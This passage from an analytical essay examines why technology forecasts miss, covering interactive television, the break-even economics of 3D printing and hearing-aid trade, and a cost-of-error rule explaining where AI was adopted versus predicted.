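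The forecasters also copied inconsistently. Newspapers, radio and television had lived on advertising for decades, so anyone who carried the old model over to the internet should have predicted that advertising would pay for it. Few did, although Esther Dyson, a technology analyst, came close when she wrote that online content would serve as advertising for other services. Similarly, anyone who copied the telephone should have predicted chat. If copying can explain both the forecasts people made and the ones they failed to make, it explains too much. Rosenberg's account describes how people think about a new system, but a forecaster cannot use it to work out which features of the old one will survive.

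Kim offers a different explanation for interactive television, based on the companies' interests. Kim distinguishes a "vertical" network, whose owner decides what is offered and on what terms, from a "lateral" one, which is more open to the public. Time Warner owned films, magazines and cables, and it said that the Orlando network would provide new outlets for its creative products. On this account, the company could imagine an open network but had little reason to build one. The two explanations are compatible, but Kim's better explains why cable companies continued with their plans after the web became popular, since by then they had an example of an open network.

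The companies also had sensible practical reasons. In *The Role of Cable Television in the NII*, Bailey and Chiddix (1997) made the industry's case that cable systems already ran past 97 per cent of American homes and could become a fast two-way network. They were right, and cable became one of the main ways Americans connect to the internet.

### Wrong sector or wrong time

Most of what Time Warner offered in Orlando is now ordinary. People watch films on demand, play games against strangers, check their bank accounts and order pizza on a screen. The forecasters therefore named the right uses but were wrong about the date and the technical route.

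How wrong the forecasts were about the date depends on the measure. Netflix began streaming films in 2007, and by 2011, about sixteen years after Orlando, it accounted for about 30 per cent of download traffic in North America at peak hours, according to the network equipment firm Sandvine. By viewing time the lag was much longer. Americans first watched more streaming than cable television in July 2022, according to the ratings company Nielsen.

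Cost explains part of the delay. The terminals in Orlando cost $4,500 each, and half a terabyte of storage filled half a room. Near the end of the trial, Higham reported in *Public’s appetite for digital TV gives taste of interactive future* that Time Warner had ordered a million simpler digital boxes at about $400 each. Streaming also had to wait until most homes had fast connections, which customers bought for other purposes. A firm could then offer films without paying for a network or a box.

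Stahlman, the sceptic, was right that the Orlando system would be too expensive for a long time, but wrong to argue that people like to leave the house to shop and rent videos. In *Newsweek* in February 1995, the astronomer Clifford Stoll mocked the idea of buying books and newspapers over the internet, pointing out that there was no trustworthy way to send money online. That was a fair description at the time, but Amazon opened five months later.

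In June 1994, before the trial began, Rosenberg applied his own argument to the information highway. In a talk reported in Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*, he advised people who thought they knew how the highway would shape the future to review a little history. The advice was good, but it didn't help a cable company decide what to build.

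Time Warner did make money from what it had learned. It had built the Orlando network to sell video on demand, but its engineers also tested data and telephone services there, and the company went on to sell both. Next TV's *FSN's Digital Legacy, 10 Years Later* reports that, ten years after the launch, Time Warner's cable division had 3.7 million customers for high-speed internet access and 1.4 million for subscription video on demand.

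## Costs that decide the first paying use: 3D printing

High costs helped to end the interactive television trials, but nobody could have used costs to predict what people would do with the internet. Costs are a better guide to the uses of 3D printing. A short calculation largely identifies its first paying use, the earliest unsubsidized use for which customers pay more than it costs. Engineers had published the calculation by 2003, about eight years before journalists began to write about a printer on every desk.

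### What the forecasters expected

Software cuts a digital design into thin slices, and a 3D printer builds the slices one on top of another. Some printers squeeze molten plastic out of a nozzle. Others spread a layer of plastic or metal powder and fuse the required shape with a laser, or bind it with glue. Engineers call the process additive manufacturing, because it adds material instead of cutting it away. The machine needs no mould, so the operator can make a different object just by loading a different file.

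According to Science News' *The 3-D Printing Revolution*, printers had been on sale since the late 1980s, but they cost tens of thousands of dollars and mostly made prototypes. Home models then appeared at about $400 to $4,000, and sales of personal printers grew by almost 300 per cent in 2011.

Bold forecasts began in 2011, when a leading article in *The Economist*, reprinted by RealClearMarkets as *How 3D Printing Technology Will Change the World*, suggested that the technology might change the world as deeply as factories had. It said that mass production could give way to customized goods of all kinds, including shoes, spectacles and kitchenware. Ryan (2011) wrote in *Manufacturing 2.0*, published in *Fortune*, that printers were "coming to a desktop near you". In 2012 Richard D'Aveni, a business professor at Dartmouth College, predicted that printing might help to break China's hold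 on manufacturing (Tuck School of Business, *Printable Future*). An article on War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy website, predicted that local production would bring "major reductions in the globalization of manufacturing". In 2017 the bank ING said that printing could eliminate up to 40 per cent of world trade by 2040.

Some of the same writers were more cautious than these lines suggest. A second *Economist* article from February 2011, reprinted by Eco-Business as *The printed world*, called downloading products and printing them at home "probably a faraway dream". The leading article doubted that village printers would replace factories and noted that Asian manufacturers could adopt the technology as easily as anyone else. It also said that printing could compete with moulding only for runs of around 1,000 items.

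### The break-even quantity

That limit follows from how the two methods spend money. In injection moulding, a machine forces melted plastic into a metal mould. The mould is expensive, but each part after that is cheap. If the mould costs *T* and each part costs *m*, a run of *N* parts costs *T* + *mN*. Printing needs no mould but costs more per part. If each printed part costs *p*, the run costs *pN*. Printing is cheaper when

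*pN* < *T* + *mN*, or *N* < *T* / (*p* − *m*).

If a mould costs 20,000, each printed part 25 and each moulded part 5, printing is cheaper for runs of fewer than 20,000 / (25 − 5) = 1,000 parts. For 100 parts, printing costs 2,500 and moulding 20,500. For 10,000 parts, printing costs 250,000 and moulding 70,000.

The formula also lets us check forecasts that the limit would rise. Neil Hopkinson, an engineer at Loughborough University, told *The Economist* that his team's process could already compete at around 1,000 items, and that he expected it to compete at tens or even hundreds of thousands within five years. For the limit to reach 100,000 in the example above, the cost of a printed part would have to fall from 25 to 5.20, almost as low as the moulded part. This is easier for small, cheap parts. Hopkinson said his process could make a plastic snowboard buckle for ten pence. If moulding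 the buckle cost five pence and the mould cost £10,000, the limit would be 200,000. The forecast therefore had a basis, but it depended on ordinary production matching a university laboratory's costs.

In 2003 Hopkinson and Phill Dickens estimated that laser sintering, which fuses powder with a laser, could make a small plastic lever for less than moulding in runs of up to about 14,000. Their limits for two other printing methods were 5,500 and 6,500, according to Additive Manufacturing Media. Ruffo, Tuck and Hague (2006), in *Cost estimation for rapid manufacturing*, recalculated the limit for laser sintering as 9,000. They assumed that the machine would run 57 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent, and they added overheads such as rent and administration. These changes raised the cost per lever in long runs from €2.20 to about €3.25, even after allowing for recycled powder. Both laser-sintering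 limits are consistent with a mould costing about €27,000 and a moulded lever costing about €0.25.

The break-even volume also depends heavily on the part. MoldMaking Technology's *When to Shift* gives the example of a part in expensive flame-retardant material, for which moulding becomes cheaper than printing after only 146 assemblies. For a run of 50, each assembly cost $4,500 by moulding, including the mould, and $1,544 by printing. For plastic parts in general, 1,000 units is still a fair rule of thumb.

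Ruffo and colleagues found a second problem with the simple formula. A sintering machine takes time to warm up and cool down however many parts it holds, so a lever printed alone costs far more than €3.25. The cost per lever levels off only when the machine is full, which took 896 levers. But the parts in a batch do not have to be alike. The printer maker EOS told *The Economist* that one machine could produce up to 450 dental crowns in a day, each for a different patient, while a dozen a day would be good output for some craft workshops.

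This is why printing suits products made to fit one person so well. A hearing-aid shell has to match one ear canal, so a mould for it could be used only once. On the figures above, the moulded shell would cost 20,005 and the printed one 25. In practice, hearing-aid makers shaped the shells largely by hand, which was much cheaper than cutting a steel mould each time. But handwork doesn't become much cheaper as the number of customers grows, so printing only had to cost less than the technician's time.

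### Which uses came first

3D printing was first used for prototypes. A designer needs only one or two copies before changing the shape, so for years aerospace, medical and car companies printed trial parts and then made the final ones conventionally. Printing also suits factory tools, such as the jigs and fixtures that hold a part in position, because a production line needs only a few of each. Prototypes and factory tools are still among the most common industrial uses. According to *国产消费级3D打印，拿下全球9成份额* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社), industrial customers mostly want jigs and fixtures, samples to check before they pay for a mould, and small runs of complex custom parts.

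Hearing aids were the first product for which an entire industry switched to 3D printing. The switch cut production from nine steps to three: scanning, modelling and printing (Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta, 2019, *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?*). The largest maker switched in fewer than 500 days, around 2007, once its printers worked well. D'Aveni wrote that no company that kept to the old methods survived. Freund and colleagues say that nearly all hearing aids are now printed. That is probably an overstatement, because their adoption chart covers only custom-made aids. However, the American maker Starkey prints 98 per cent of its aids, according to a briefing by USITC, the US trade commission.

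The same logic applies to dental aligners, the clear plastic trays that straighten teeth in small steps, except that manufacturers print the moulds rather than the trays. Each patient needs a series of trays, and each tray is formed over its own one-off mould.

Aircraft parts and implants need an extra term in the formula, because a printed part can be better as well as cheaper than the part it replaces. If a printed part is worth *v* more to the buyer, the limit becomes *T* / (*p* − *m* − *v*). In 2011 engineers at the aerospace group EADS were printing titanium brackets about 60 per cent lighter than machined ones. *The Economist* put the fuel saving from removing one kilogram from an airliner at about $3,000 a year. Over ten years that is $30,000, so a bracket that saved a kilogram would be the better choice at any quantity even if it cost $2,000 more to print. Machining titanium from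 a solid block can also waste 90 per cent of the metal, which makes *m* high. For implants, the extra value comes from a printed lattice that encourages bone to grow into the metal.

The extra term may also explain some recent uses that the simple rule would miss. 财联社 lists hinges for folding phones and titanium watch frames among the fastest-growing uses, and companies make both in large numbers. For these parts, printing competes with machining hard metal, which is slow and wasteful, rather than with moulding plastic.

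Industry still provides most of the revenue from 3D printing. Wohlers Associates' *New Wohlers Report 2026 Values Additive Manufacturing Market at $24.2B* (2026) puts worldwide revenue in 2025 at $24.2 billion, up 10.9 per cent, with 48 per cent of it from printing services. Defence provides the most revenue, followed by aerospace, medicine and research, according to 3Dnatives (2026). AM Research's *3D Printing Market Hits $16B in 2025 as Growth Picks Up Again* (2026) puts the total at only $16 billion, so the figure depends a good deal on what analysts include.

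Business forecasters predicted the sectors fairly well and the dates less well. McKinsey's *Additive manufacturing* named aerospace and defence, cars, medicine and consumer goods as the main sources of growth, which matches the later ranking except for cars and consumer goods. It also reported that several analysts expected a market of at least $20 billion by 2020. The industry reached that figure in about 2023 based on Wohlers Associates' growth rates, but still had not reached it in 2025 by AM Research's count.

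### Hearing aids and world trade

The forecast that 3D printing would shrink trade assumed that a company would have no reason to ship an object if it could send a file and print the object near the customer. Hearing aids are a good test of this forecast because nearly the whole industry switched to 3D printing at about the same time, while the makers of many similar products did not.

Freund and colleagues compared exports of hearing aids with exports of other goods before and after 2007. Their data cover 117 countries and 330 products from 1995 to 2016. They estimated

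log(exports) = country-product effect + country-year effect + *β* × *H*,

where *H* is 1 for hearing aids from 2007 onwards and 0 otherwise. The first effect removes lasting differences, such as Denmark's long-standing strength in hearing aids. The second removes anything that hit all of a country's exports in one year, such as a recession. What remains, *β*, measures how far hearing aids pulled away from other products. If companies had started printing near their customers, it should have been negative.

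Compared with the most similar goods, other high-tech instruments, *β* was 0.456, which means that exports were 58 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been (*e* to the power 0.456 is 1.58). With broader comparison groups, the estimated gain was as high as 78 per cent. The standard error of 0.157 gives a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from about 16 to 115 per cent, but a fall in trade is very unlikely on these figures.

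The economists also used a second method. For each of 33 countries that exported hearing aids throughout the period, they combined the country's other instrument exports into a weighted mix that had moved like its hearing-aid exports before 2007. By 2016 actual hearing-aid exports were about 56 per cent above the mix. They then ran the same test on randomly chosen other products, as if those had switched to printing, and about 12 per cent of the trials showed a gap at least as large, so this evidence is weaker. According to 3D ADEPT Media, a later version of the study reported that exports doubled or nearly doubled within five years.

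Their explanation is that printing made hearing aids better and cheaper, so people bought more. The unit price of American imports fell by about a quarter after 2007. Among Americans over 70 with hearing loss, the share using an aid had been flat at about 26 per cent but rose to 32 per cent by 2013. Production stayed in specialized plants because firms needed scanners, software and skilled technicians as well as a printer costing about $150,000. A shell weighs very little, so shipping it costs almost nothing. Dentistry developed similarly. The British company Renishaw prints crowns and bridges and exports them to laboratories across Europe, while dentists have not installed the machines themselves.

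The main weakness is that only one product switched. Anything else that happened to hearing aids around 2007 would also affect *β*, and the industry went through a wave of mergers in 2006. The economists therefore looked at 35 other kinds of product that manufacturers could at least partly print, and found that exports of these rose by only about 6 per cent relative to other goods. Light products such as spectacles gained most, while imports of heavy ones, mainly machinery, fell, so the forecasts of shrinking trade may have been right about bulky goods. ING's date of 2040 is still far off, and UC San Diego Today notes that the gain in trade could be short-lived if printers become cheap enough for local firms or consumers.

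### Home printers

The first wave of home printers did badly. Stratasys, a maker of industrial printers, bought MakerBot, the best-known home brand, in 2013. Its rival 3D Systems stopped selling its Cube home printer at the end of 2015.

For a household, the fixed cost is the printer itself, so the calculation differs from a factory's. If a printer costs *K*, a shop charges *s* for an item and the plastic to print it costs *q*, the printer pays for itself after *K* / (*s* − *q*) items. With items that cost $10 in a shop and $1 to print, a $2,000 printer needs about 222 of them and a $300 printer about 33. A household therefore saves money only if it prints a lot, whereas a factory gains from printing when it wants few copies. The calculation leaves out failed prints and the owner's time, which make printing less worthwhile, and the pleasure of making things, which makes it more so. It also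 doesn't apply to objects that many people cannot buy in a shop, such as firearms.

Since about 2023, a group of Shenzhen companies has sold printers that are cheaper and much easier to use. 财联社 reports that China exported 3.62 million printers in the first half of 2026, up 90 per cent on a year earlier, for 9.6 billion yuan. That is about 2,650 yuan each, or less than $400. Four Shenzhen firms ship about nine-tenths of the world's consumer printers. One of them, Creality, listed in Hong Kong in 2026, and its shares opened at HK$33.80 against an issue price of HK$18.80 (Xu, 2026, *Creality’s Listing*). Formnext's *Uneven growth in a maturing industry* (2026) reports that another, Bambu Lab, forecasts revenue of more than €1 billion.

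Printers have also become easier to use. Earlier owners had to adjust the machine, set its parameters and design the object. Newer printers level themselves and check for faults, and Bambu Lab's online library offers nearly three million ready-made designs. Factories needed similar complementary changes before they benefited from electric motors. Owners also seem to be using the machines. Filament, the plastic thread that most home printers use, was the fastest-growing printing material in 2025, with revenue up 18.5 per cent (UL Prospector, 2026).

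Millions of people now own a home 3D printer, about fifteen years after the first forecasts, so part of the error was timing. But the forecast of one in every home is still far from true. Bambu Lab had sold just over a million printers in China by June 2026, and China has nearly 500 million households, so at most about one household in 500 could own one of its machines. The true share is lower because many of the printers are not in homes. By one estimate, which its source admits is incomplete, several thousand Chinese "print farms" use about 300,000 consumer printers to fill bulk orders, and the largest has 15,000. Unlike a household, a farm can spread each machine's cost over many customers.

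D'Aveni's forecast about China looks worse. He said only that 3D printing might help end China's dominance of manufacturing, but so far Chinese companies have taken over most consumer printer production as well.

### Applying the rule in advance

Several people applied the rule before the boom. *Rapid prototyping for direct manufacture* (Hopkinson and Dickens, 2001) used a cost analysis done with the car-parts maker Delphi and expert opinions from an internet conference, partly to identify suitable products. The 2003 study of the lever and its 2006 revision came out while hearing-aid makers were still moving to printing.

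Hearing-aid makers had seen the use even earlier, without a formula. They tried printing in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but it was not good enough. Three developments then made it practical. In 2001 two Danish graduate students built a scanner for hearing-aid shells, in 2002 a German firm launched a skin-safe printing material, and in 2005 the hearing-aid maker Phonak bought a new type of printer whose shells eventually matched the traditional ones. A forecaster who used the break-even rule in 1990 would have picked the right product about fifteen years too early.

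The rule also covers too many products. Nearly anything becomes a run of one if the customer wants it customized, which is how *The Economist* arrived at shoes and kitchenware. People need a hearing aid that fits, but few will pay extra for a personal spatula. A better rule would cover only products that companies already made to individual measure, since their customers had shown that they would pay for it. That rule includes hearing aids and dental crowns and excludes kitchenware. It would still have wrongly included some products, such as made-to-measure shoes, and the added condition is much easier to think of after seeing which products succeeded.

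People who knew the formula were still overconfident about how fast its inputs would change. The leading article that compared printing with the coming of the factory also gave the 1,000-item limit and predicted that it would rise as the technology matured. Hopkinson, who had helped work out the limit, expected it to rise at least tenfold by 2016. In 2026, small runs are still among the main reasons industrial customers print parts.

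## Tolerance for error: where AI was expected and where it was adopted

The break-even rule for 3D printing assumes that the printed part is good. An AI system's answer may be wrong, so anyone forecasting AI's uses also has to consider tolerance for error, which depends on how much damage a wrong result would do in a given use and how easily someone can catch it beforehand. A programmer can often find a faulty line of code in minutes by running the program, while a doctor may not learn of a missed tumour for a year.

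The best-known forecasts of the 2010s were about medicine, driving and routine jobs. By late 2026 people were using AI most for software, writing, customer support, looking things up and personal advice.

### Four forecasts from the 2010s

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026). But American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic had 55 per cent more of them than in 2016 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). The US government expects radiology jobs to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, against 3 per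 cent for all occupations (CNN, *This job has become the ultimate case study*).

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted how well a machine would read an image, and for some kinds of scan he has been proved right, but his advice assumed that reading images was most of a radiologist's job. The Decoder reports in *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* that Hinton has since said he focused too narrowly on image analysis and had the direction right but the timing wrong. He did choose the right part of medicine, since about three-quarters of the AI devices that American regulators have authorized are for radiology.

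IBM's forecast about cancer care did worse. After its Watson system beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM worked with leading American cancer hospitals on software to recommend treatments. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston shelved its version after spending about $62 million, according to University of Texas auditors. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that IBM's internal documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and that Watson's trainers had relied heavily on invented patients. IBM sold its health division's data and analytics business in 2022. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, two-thirds of American doctors said they used AI, more of them for notes and billing codes than for help with diagnosis.

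Self-driving trucks have arrived later than expected. In October 2016 Otto, a start-up that Uber had just bought, sent a truckload of beer 120 miles down a Colorado highway with nobody in the driver's seat. The next year the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, warned that automation could remove up to 4.4 million of 6.4 million driving jobs in America and Europe by 2030. Uber closed its truck unit in 2018. In 2025 another company, Aurora, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver, but it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Aurora planned a fleet in the hundreds for 2026, while America has about two million heavy-truck drivers.

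The fourth forecast covered the whole economy. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne ranked 702 American occupations by how easily computers could take them over. They labelled 70 by hand, then trained a program to label the rest using government ratings of the dexterity, creativity and social skill each job needs. They judged 47 per cent of American jobs to be at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two, but did not estimate how many of those jobs employers would automate.

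Their ranking is a poor match for how people later used AI. They gave restaurant cooks a 96 per cent chance of automation, bartenders and dishwashers 77 per cent each, and software developers about 4 per cent. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a measure of how much of each occupation's work people were already doing with Claude. Cooks, bartenders and dishwashers scored zero, and computer programmers scored highest, at 75 per cent.

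Frey and Osborne had some successes, such as giving data entry clerks a 99 per cent chance of automation. These clerks score 67 per cent on Anthropic's measure, among the highest of any occupation. The forecast also covered robots and extends to 2033. But Frey and Osborne expected automation to reach low-paid work first, and with AI the pattern has been closer to the reverse. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that three later measures focused on AI rise with wages, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.54. Frey and Osborne had treated creativity as an obstacle to automation, but language models turned out to be good at drafting text and code.

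### Where people use AI

No single count covers all AI users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a US Census Bureau survey of about 117,000 firms, answered between November 2025 and early 2026. About 18 per cent of firms were using AI in some part of the business, but this figure is approximate because only about one firm in ten replied. The AI companies count use of their own products. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* describes how companies use ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarizes a 2025 study of ChatGPT users. The Decoder reports Anthropic's figures for February 2026.

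| Who or what was counted | Leading uses | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI | Sales and marketing 52%, strategy 45%, IT 41% | Bonney and colleagues |
| Workers' tasks with generative AI, US firms | Writing or editing 85%, finding information 50%, analysing documents 47% | Bonney and colleagues |
| ChatGPT messages, 2025 | Practical guidance 29%, finding information 24%, writing 24% | United Nations University |
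| Companies' messages to OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Coding and operating computer systems, nearly 75% together | OpenAI |
| Use of Claude's website and apps, February 2026 | Coding 35% | The Decoder |

AI does more work in software than in any other field, but more firms and people use it for writing. An AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with tools, produces far more text than a chatbot answering questions. In June 2026 OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced 64 per cent of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT at the company's business customers. Computing and mathematical work made up about 30 per cent of Claude use in the June Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), although those occupations account for 4 per cent of American jobs. On ChatGPT, by contrast, programming made up about 4 per cent of messages in 2025.

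The order of the most common uses has been fairly stable for individual users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) still listed guidance, writing and finding information as the leading uses. Images and other media were growing fastest and had reached 7.8 per cent of messages. Microsoft's researchers studied 200,000 conversations from 2024 with its Copilot assistant and found that people most often wanted help gathering information and writing.

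Customer support is harder to see in these figures because companies build AI into their own systems, so customers never open a chatbot's website. Customer service representatives came second to programmers in Anthropic's March ranking, mainly because of this kind of business use.

Much AI use is personal, though most of that is not companionship. Personal conversations make up about 35 per cent of Claude chats on weekdays and nearly half at weekends, when people ask for fewer business letters and more emotional support, medical information and investment advice. More than 80 per cent of conversations that produce recipes, guidance or creative writing are personal. In the 2025 study, users expressed feelings or views without asking for anything in 11 per cent of ChatGPT messages, and only about 2 per cent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection.

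In May 2026, 39.7 per cent of American information firms and 33.9 per cent of finance and insurance firms were using AI, compared with about 14 per cent of retailers, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. AI's first real impact is clear in adoption data but hardly visible in output data. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives in four countries and found that more than 80 per cent of firms reported no effect on either productivity or employment over the previous three years.

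### When errors outweigh the saving

A simple rule explains much of this pattern. Suppose that using AI for a task saves *s* in labour. Someone spends *v* checking the result. The AI is right with probability *r*, so it makes an error with probability 1 − *r*. The check catches a share *d* of the errors, and each of these costs *f* to fix. The rest get through, and each costs *L*. The use pays if

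*s* > *v* + (1 − *r*) × [*d* × *f* + (1 − *d*) × *L*].

Suppose using AI for a coding task saves 50 before the costs of testing and errors. Running the tests costs 5, and the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. The tests catch 95 per cent of errors. A caught error costs 20 to fix and a missed one costs 500, so the average error costs 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 500 = 44. With an error in one task in ten, errors cost 4.4 per task. Testing and errors together cost 9.4, far less than the 50 saved.

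A diagnosis might offer the same saving of 50 with a more accurate AI, one that is right 98 per cent of the time. A doctor's check costs 20 and catches only half of the errors, because the doctor has little to compare the answer with. A caught error again costs 20, but a missed one costs 50,000, so the average error costs 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50,000 = 25,010. With errors in two cases in a hundred, that is about 500 per case, or about 520 including the check. The total cost is more than ten times the saving, although the AI makes a fifth as many mistakes as in the coding example.

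Improving the AI enough to reverse this result would take a long time. With the other figures unchanged, the AI is worth using for the diagnosis only if it is right more than 99.88 per cent of the time. Better checking would also reverse the result, if the doctor could catch 97 per cent of errors at the same cost of 20. The AI would still be worth using for the coding task if it were right only half the time, since the total cost would be 27.

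A driverless truck has nobody to catch its mistakes, so *d* is zero and the rule simplifies to *s* > (1 − *r*) × *L*. If a trip saves $200 in driver's pay and a serious crash costs $1 million, the truck must have less than one serious crash per 5,000 trips. Trucks may be able to achieve that rate, but a company has to drive a great many miles to show it.

High average scores can also hide unreliable answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains questions that people find easy but at least one leading model got wrong, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions are grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, the average fell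 to 85.8 per cent.

If errors occurred at random, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time. The best models did better because their errors were concentrated in particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Asking the model again will catch some errors but not these, so a user needs another way to check answers.

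Programmers can check AI-written code for errors by running it. Readers of an AI system's prose or opinions have fewer signs that something is wrong. In 40 per cent of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Most failures also came without a warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39 per cent of their failures, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent.

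Mistakes about images made up 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. For one Google model, raising the reasoning effort from low to high added 42 percentage points in mathematics and 3 in vision. This is only indirect evidence about radiology, because the pictures showed everyday scenes and hospitals use specialized software.

The rule leaves out the mistakes that people make. On the original question in each family, a single human volunteer was right 90.8 per cent of the time. A fairer test would subtract the cost of the errors people would make without AI. In the diagnosis example, if doctors working alone err in 3 per cent of cases and catch half of those errors, their mistakes cost about 750 per case, and switching to an AI that costs 520 is clearly worthwhile. If they err in 1 per cent of cases, their mistakes cost 250 and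 switching is still not worthwhile. The AI breaks even when doctors err in about 1.9 per cent of cases.

The result for medicine therefore depends on how good the doctors are and how they share the work with AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists used AI to decide which breast scans needed one reader and which needed two. They made 44 per cent fewer readings without missing more cancers. Smithsonian magazine describes a harder arrangement, in which AI reads every scan and the radiologist has to find the rare mistake among answers that are nearly all correct. People do this tedious work badly, so *d* may well be low.

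Checking also takes more time as AI does more. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Automated tests save much of this time, which is another advantage for software.

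The rule has two weaknesses. The figures in these examples are invented, and anyone who already knows which uses succeeded can pick figures that fit. The rule also takes the AI's ability as given. A forecaster who applied it in 2016 would have been rightly cautious about radiology, but would have had no reason to choose software, because no AI could write useful programs then.

### A forecast that largely matched

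The best evidence against the claim that forecasters pick the wrong uses comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors released in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. They rated about 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. A task scored 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it took at the same quality, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a measure of "exposure", meaning how much of a job AI could speed up, which is different from how often people use AI in a given setting.

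Eloundou and co-authors had estimated that a model alone would speed up about 15 per cent of American workers' tasks (those scored 1), and that adding extra software would raise the share to between 47 and 56 per cent (those scored 1 or 0.5). When Anthropic later matched Claude's use to these tasks, 68 per cent of it fell on tasks that scored 1, and 97 per cent on tasks that scored 1 or 0.5. If use had been spread at random, those shares would have been about one in seven and about half. The comparison is rough, because the estimates count tasks and Anthropic's figures count use, but the gap is too large to be luck.

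The match is looser for whole occupations. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares the 2023 scores with Anthropic's observed use in 756 occupations. The correlation is 0.64 (0.70 by rank), so the scores account for about 41 per cent of the variation in use between occupations. Newer scores that take account of each job's context raise the correlation only to 0.69.

Part of this agreement is built into the measure. Anthropic counts a task as used only if Eloundou and co-authors rated it feasible, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that a hybrid score of this kind cannot be independent evidence of adoption. The effect is probably small, because the rule excludes only the 3 per cent of use that fell on tasks with a score of 0. Some of the correlation also comes from the difference between desk jobs and manual ones, which was easy to predict.

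*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) offers a more independent test, using a survey that asked workers whether they used generative AI. The scores from 2023 tracked their answers closely, and the paper's own measure of what generative AI can do had a correlation of about 0.57 with them. Exposure to the earlier kind of machine learning did not explain who used generative AI. Many forecasters studied the AI of the 2010s very carefully, but this would have given them little idea which occupations would use AI in the 2020s.

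No forecast could match all the records of use, because the records differ. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) ranks 22 groups of occupations by their use of AI on several platforms. The rankings from different samples of Claude's use agree at above 0.85, but they agree with those from Copilot, ChatGPT and a population survey at 0.43 to 0.79. When Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 of its users how much of their work AI could do, the answers rose with both the 2023 scores and Anthropic's own measure, though users reported more than Anthropic had observed.

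The 2023 scores were much better at ruling tasks out than at showing which ones people would soon hand over. Language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33 per cent of that work by Anthropic's March measure. Authorizing drug refills for pharmacies has a top score, yet Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. Anthropic said feasible tasks might see little use for reasons including legal limits, special software and the need for human checks. A pharmacist's error can poison someone, so the gap between score and use is what one would expect from the error rule. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) scores data entry clerks, information security analysts and software testers lower than the 2023 scores did, although all three occupations use Claude heavily, so newer methods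 have not clearly improved on the original.

An accurate forecast of how AI will be used does not necessarily predict its effect on jobs. The government's job projections are slightly weaker for occupations where Claude does more of the work, but they are not related to the 2023 scores alone. Companies have also misjudged what they would gain from AI. Economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons for using it did not consistently match later results in their industries, TechInformed reports.

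Eloundou and co-authors had a large advantage over Hinton or Frey and Osborne because they had already used the technology they were forecasting. Edmund Berkeley was in a similar position when he drew up specifications for an insurer's computer within a year of ENIAC's appearance. Eloundou and co-authors also asked a narrower question, about individual tasks, much as the engineers who foresaw the electric factory had asked what a motor would do in a machine shop.

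### Other explanations

Regulation is the most obvious alternative explanation to the error rule. A hospital needs approval for diagnostic software, while a programmer can use a coding agent without it. OpenAI ranks eight industries on four measures of use, and health care comes sixth or seventh on each. But finance is also heavily regulated, and it adopted AI sooner than retail did. Texas has allowed driverless vehicles on its roads since 2017, but Aurora didn't make its first driverless deliveries there until eight years later. The two explanations also overlap, because governments tend to regulate work in which a mistake can kill or ruin someone. Regulation probably delays some uses that would already be profitable, but it cannot explain the whole pattern.

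Another possible explanation is that AI does best where it has the most training data. The internet is full of code and prose, while hospitals keep scans private. The supply of data explains much of what models can do, including why they did so well at writing, which has no equivalent of a programmer's tests. It explains less about radiology. The US National Institutes of Health released more than 100,000 chest X-rays in 2017, and specialized software became accurate on some scans without replacing the people who read them. In software, the tests that catch a user's errors also give developers a way to train models, so good data and easy checking often occur together.

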